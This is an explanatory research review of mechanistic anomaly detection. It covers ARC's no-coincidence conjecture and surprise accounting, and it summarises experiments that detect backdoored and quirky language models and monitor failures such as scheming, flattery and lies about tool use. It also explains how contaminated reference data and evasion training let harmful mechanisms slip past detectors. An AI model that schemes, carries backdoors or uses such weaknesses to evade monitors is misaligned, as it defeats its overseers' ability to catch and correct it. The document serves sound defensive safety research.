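ARC hadn't worked directly on the conjecture for some time before publishing it, and no proof or refutation seems to have appeared by December 2026. Dunbar and Aaronson think a proof with an accurate verifier would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. A refutation would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and that we should expect them inside AI models.

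We could learn less than that about trained models from either result. A proof might not show how to find the advice, and the advice might not be an explanation in the ordinary sense, as ARC acknowledges. For example, a verifier could accept a circuit whenever the advice is a fast program that prints the circuit and is at least eight bits shorter than it. Fewer than 1% of random circuits have such a program, so this verifier meets the second condition. If a network's training code, data and random seed took up less space than its weights, they would count as valid advice, and we would have learned nothing about why the network behaves as it does. Nobody knows whether such a verifier would accept every circuit with P, but if it did, the conjecture would be true for a reason of little use to interpretability.

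A refutation would have to show that every possible verifier misses some circuits with P, but these could be strange circuits that gradient descent would never find. It would have to show that they exist without presenting a family of them and a proof that they all have P, because a verifier could accept that proof as advice. A refutation would still undermine ARC's general reason for expecting explanations, and ARC says this might change its research direction.

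A complete proof may be impossible for a similar reason. ARC suspects that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle the conjecture if it is true, because they probably can't rule out that some circuit has P by chance. Researchers could still find a specific verifier that seems to work and test it on circuits built to fool it.

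## Choosing the reference for surprise-based anomaly detection

The no-coincidence conjecture is about whether very surprising behaviour always has an explanation. To apply it to a real network, we also have to measure how surprising a behaviour is and how much of the surprise an explanation removes. Both measurements need a reference model, which assigns a probability to every possible observation. The surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference. Base-2 logarithms give surprise in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats, which are about 1.44 bits each.

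Suppose a network gives yes-or-no answers to 10,000 inputs and answers yes every time. If the reference treats the answers as independent coin flips, this result has probability 2^(−10,000), or 10,000 bits of surprise. If the reference is a wide random ReLU network with two hidden layers, whose outputs are strongly correlated, the probability is roughly 1 in 10,000, or about 13 bits.

### What an explanation costs

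In June 2024, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposed a way to score explanations:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the free choices in the explanation, meaning the details that have no further explanation. Suppose we find a structure in the weights that makes the network answer yes every time, and describing it takes 300 bits. No surprise remains, so the total falls from 10,000 bits to 300. A list of all the answers would also remove the surprise, but the list itself takes 10,000 bits, so the total would not change.

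An incomplete explanation can have a lower total of explanation length plus remaining surprise than a complete one. If a 100-bit explanation makes each yes 99% likely, about 145 bits of surprise remain, for a total of 245. But if the reference is the random ReLU network, there are only 13 bits of surprise to explain, so either explanation would add more bits than it removes.

ARC works through the method on a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit takes eight inputs and returns TRUE for all 256 combinations. Its two halves use the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results.

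| What the explanation points out | Cost in bits | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves match up | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that every AND in one half is an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing that single gate removes more than half of the surprise. The pattern of NOT gates hardly lowers the total by itself, because it takes 15 bits to describe and removes about as many bits of surprise. But together with the last seven bits, it shows that the two halves of the circuit always compute opposite values, so one of them is always TRUE.

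There is probably no better explanation, because ARC built the circuit by choosing one half at random and adding its exact negation. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two are equal, we have no reason to expect a better explanation.

The bit counts in the table also depend on a reference class. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit only because the calculation assumes each gate was equally likely to be AND or OR. If the reference class allowed all 16 functions of two bits, identifying this gate would take four bits. ARC had no general rule for choosing the class when it published the method.

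ARC imagines pairing a neural network with a general explanation that has adjustable parameters. While the network trains, gradient descent would also tune these parameters to minimise the total surprise. One intended use is to recognise inputs that the explanation doesn't cover.

### From an explanation to an alarm

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to identify inputs on which a model produces its output in an unusual way, even if the input and output both look normal. Paul Christiano introduced the idea in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, with the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The cameras may show a diamond because it is still there, or because a thief has tampered with them.

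The proposed method has these steps:

1. Collect trusted inputs on which the diamond appears safe and, as far as anyone can tell, is safe.
2. Explain from the model's weights why it so often predicts a safe-looking diamond on these inputs.
3. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of these predictions that bad mechanisms could account for.
4. Consider every selection of mechanisms from the explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour.
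5. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond on a new input, check whether every such selection accounts for the prediction. If one doesn't, flag the input.

The right value of ε depends on what the trusted data contain. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in 90% of the trusted cases, a guard stops a thief in 9.9%, and a thief has secretly tampered with the cameras in 0.1%. With ε = 0.2%, we can leave out tampering and still account for 99.9% of the behaviour, so the method flags new cases of tampering and nothing else. With ε = 0.05%, every permitted selection includes tampering, so the method never flags it. With ε = 10%, we can also leave out the guard, so the method also flags successful defences of the diamond.

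The guard problem is more serious if the trusted data contain no attempted thefts, because any defence is then a new mechanism. Christiano's tentative solution uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If a guard stops the thief, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is still there, but if a thief fakes both readings, the diamond is not their common cause. ARC had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better theory of explanations.

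Christiano also hoped to catch models that behave well in training only so they can do harm later. In training, such a model's answers would vary with what it believes about the world, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. A later change in that decision might count as a new mechanism. But the model may have been pursuing the same goal all along, so it could still be acting for its usual reason when it first does harm.

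In June 2026, Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that nobody had turned the hope for mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Winer could not say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, although many people there still thought it possible. The idea is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on why models get a low loss.

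Experimenters can't wait for such explanations, so they usually fit a probability distribution to a model's activations on trusted inputs and flag any input whose activations are surprising under it.

### How the wrong reference reverses the ranking

If the reference is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the surprise of an activation a is

(a − μ)² / (2σ²)

in nats, plus a constant that is the same for every input. (For a continuous quantity, the formula uses probability density in place of probability.)

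Suppose an activation in a trained network has mean 8 and standard deviation 1 on trusted inputs, and equals 3 on an anomalous input. We can score the trusted and anomalous inputs with a random-weight reference, for which the activation has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or with a reference fitted to the trained network.

| Reference | Typical trusted input (8) | Anomalous input (3) |
|---|---|---|
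| Random weights: mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 32 nats | 4.5 nats |
| Fitted to trusted inputs: mean 8, standard deviation 1 | 0 nats | 12.5 nats |

The random-weight reference ranks the inputs in the wrong order. A trusted input falls below 3 only about once in 3.5 million cases, so a detector with this reference would flag almost every trusted input before the anomaly. Flagging the lowest scores instead wouldn't solve the problem, because an anomaly at 13 is just as far from the trusted average as one at 3 but scores 84.5 nats, more than a typical trusted input.

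The random-weight reference averages over weights, but anomaly detection depends on how the activation varies over inputs. The 32 nats are evidence that this network is unlike a random one, which is useful for deciding whether the network as a whole needs an explanation. But most of that surprise comes from training and is present on every normal input.

Calculating the reference from the weights could in principle avoid this mistake, if the calculation describes how the trained network's activations vary over inputs. Existing estimators for wide random networks do this reliably only while the weights are still close to random.

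### Many activations at once

Real detectors score thousands of activations together. The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance D, given by

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the vector of activations, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance on trusted inputs. Half of D² is the surprise under a Gaussian with this mean and covariance, apart from a constant. The distance counts a shift more heavily in directions where trusted inputs vary little. For example, a shift of 0.5 adds 12.5 nats along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.125 nats along one with a standard deviation of 1.

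Directions in which normal inputs produce little variation can be the most useful for detecting anomalies. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores how much a language model's activations change from one layer to the next. The clearest anomalies appeared in these low-variation dimensions. A layer of independent random weights has no preferred output directions, so a reference that averages over such weights can't show which directions vary little in a trained network.

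### EleutherAI's models with planted quirks

Testing a detector requires a model that is known to produce its answers in more than one way. In 2023, EleutherAI fine-tuned language models to answer accurately if the prompt began with "Alice", but to follow a fixed and unreliable rule if it began with "Bob". EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that a simple detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.95 at telling Bob prompts from Alice prompts, although a detector could do this perfectly just by checking the name.

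*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using 16 names for each role. The trusted inputs were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test inputs were hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names or twelve Bob-like names. A good detector therefore had to flag the unreliable rule without flagging every unfamiliar name or hard question.

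The table shows average AUROCs for two fine-tuned models. Local outlier factor compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its neighbours are. Quantum entropy also uses a batch of unlabelled test inputs, to find directions in which they vary more than the trusted inputs do.

| Features and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
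| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Effects of attention heads, local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Performance varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detectors were almost perfect for both models. On questions about city populations, the average over all detectors was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, which is no better than guessing. Llama's quirks were weaker outside arithmetic, but EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* describes the model as still clearly quirky, and concludes that a model can develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these detectors don't reliably catch.

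Differences between the trusted and test inputs may also have made the detectors less accurate. In the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and over 99% were "false" in the test set, so even normal test inputs differed from the trusted ones in an obvious but harmless way. The average AUROC for Mistral was only 0.52.

The detectors mostly succeeded or failed together. Across tasks and layers, the results for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for a detector that counts SAE latents never active on trusted inputs. Johnston and colleagues found that success depended mainly on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, compared with the overall variation. When the squared distance between these averages was less than 1% of the total variance, no detector did well.

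Scores based on the effects of attention heads came closer to measuring a mechanism. They estimate how much the model's answer would change if each head produced its average output. These scores sometimes worked where activations failed, for example on Llama's judgements of whether a text was positive. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* concluded that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that used only activations. EleutherAI later gave the work a lower priority.

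One of these experiments changed only the reference. EleutherAI had a normalising flow for Llama, a network trained to transform the original model's activations into independent variables with mean zero and a fixed spread. Johnston and colleagues applied it to the quirky models. Scoring the results against the fixed distribution gave an average AUROC of 0.58, while scoring them against the mean and covariance of the transformed trusted activations gave 0.74. On addition problems, the averages over layers were 0.48 and 0.99. The features were identical, so the fixed reference caused the failure. That reference came from a trained network, but from before the fine-tuning and on different text.

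### Backdoors and unforeseen failures

More recent experiments have used other ways of describing normal behaviour. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare how inputs respond to small changes in the weights:

1. Start from the trained weights and take many small, noisy steps that stay close to them.
2. At each step, measure the loss on every trusted input and on the new input, treating the original model's own answers as correct.
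3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs. Flag the new input if the average correlation is low.

If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, damaging it should raise the loss on both. Although the steps are random, they stay near the trained weights, so the method still compares the new input with the trained network's normal behaviour.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with backdoors, which are planted behaviours that a trigger sets off. One trigger was a special tag in the prompt, and another was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer. Both made the model reply with a hostile sentence. The table gives AUROCs for prompts on which the models behaved as intended.

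| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Keenan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, tag | 1,024 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2B, tag | 4,096 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Llama 8B, tag | 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2B, software engineer | 16,384 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The method's advantage is largest for the software engineer trigger, which doesn't have to depend on any single word. It takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, versus about 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged. These backdoors were planted and have a fixed response, whereas a harmful mechanism that arises in ordinary training may share more with normal behaviour. People can also train a model to evade detectors that use only its activations.

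In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of failures, including flattery, scheming and lies about using software tools. They trained a guard model to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, but kept these failures out of its training data. With a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model built on Gemma 2 9B caught 38.8% of the failures on average. Adding a Mahalanobis detector raised this to 44.8%, but the combination caught fewer than 10% of the lies about tools and fewer than 2% of the answers containing insecure code.

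The average improved by 6 percentage points with activations from the guard model's last token, but by only 0.6 with those from the pretrained model it was based on. Feng and colleagues think that training the guard model to separate safe from unsafe conversations made its activations more useful for this purpose.

They also used a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations to predict each token of a new one, and counted conversations with a high average surprise per token as anomalous. Adding this score to the guard model raised the average to 43.1%. The score worked well for flattery, which involves many unusual words, but not for lies about tools, where only a few tokens are unusual. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token conversation each carry ten extra bits, the average rises by only 0.1 bits per token.

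### When the reference absorbs the harm

Fitting the reference to a trained network can make a harmful mechanism look normal if that mechanism was already active on some of the trusted inputs. In the earlier example, an activation averages 8 on good inputs and 3 on harmful ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows how much more surprising, in nats, a harmful input at 3 is than a typical good one at 8 when some of the trusted inputs are secretly harmful. The last column uses a mixture of two Gaussians as the reference, which is more flexible and can fit both groups.

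| Harmful share of trusted inputs | Single Gaussian | Mixture of two Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 4.6 |
| 5% | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The mixture fits the trusted data better than the single Gaussian, which makes it worse at detecting the harm. So we can't predict how well a reference will work in a detector from how well it fits the trusted data.

With thousands of activations, even a little contamination can hide a large effect. If a share c of the trusted inputs use a harmful mechanism that shifts the activations by a fixed amount, the fitted Gaussian is wider in the direction of the shift. The shift, however large, can therefore add at most (1 − c)/c to a typical harmful input's squared Mahalanobis distance. For c = 1%, the limit is 99. If 4,096 activations are jointly Gaussian, good inputs have squared distances of around 4,096 with a standard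 deviation of about 90, so the harmful inputs hardly stand out.

Contamination can also enter through the covariance alone. A baseline detector in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) takes its mean from safe examples but its covariance from the whole training pool. Any unsafe examples in that pool would widen the Gaussian in the directions that should count as anomalous.

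Keenan and colleagues measured how contaminating the trusted set affects anomaly detection on an image classifier with a backdoor. With a clean trusted set, the version of their method that compares an image with each class separately had an AUROC of 0.997. This fell to 0.878 when 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor's trigger, but stayed at 0.997 when 5% contained the trigger of a different backdoor. So the drop came from including the same mechanism in the trusted set, rather than from contamination in general.

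Developers can use the same effect to stop false alarms. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, and the guard model with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of them. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data, it flagged 7.6%, and its average success on real failures didn't change. But developers have to be sure that the conversations they add are harmless, since a few harmful examples might just as easily lead the detector to treat similar ones as normal.

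A second language model can also serve as the reference. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes this model until its activations match those of a suspect model on benign prompts, then measures how much the two differ on new prompts. The reference model copies the suspect model's harmless peculiarities, so these no longer cause alarms. The method can detect a hidden behaviour only if the benign prompts never trigger it, because otherwise the reference model can learn to copy that behaviour too.

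*Hodoscope* (2026) compares groups of AI agents with one another, so it needs no trusted set. It summarises their actions and looks for kinds of action that are more common in one group than in the others, even if they aren't rare overall. People then judge whether the difference is misbehaviour or just another strategy. This could reveal cheating that only one model has learned, but not cheating that is equally common in all of them.
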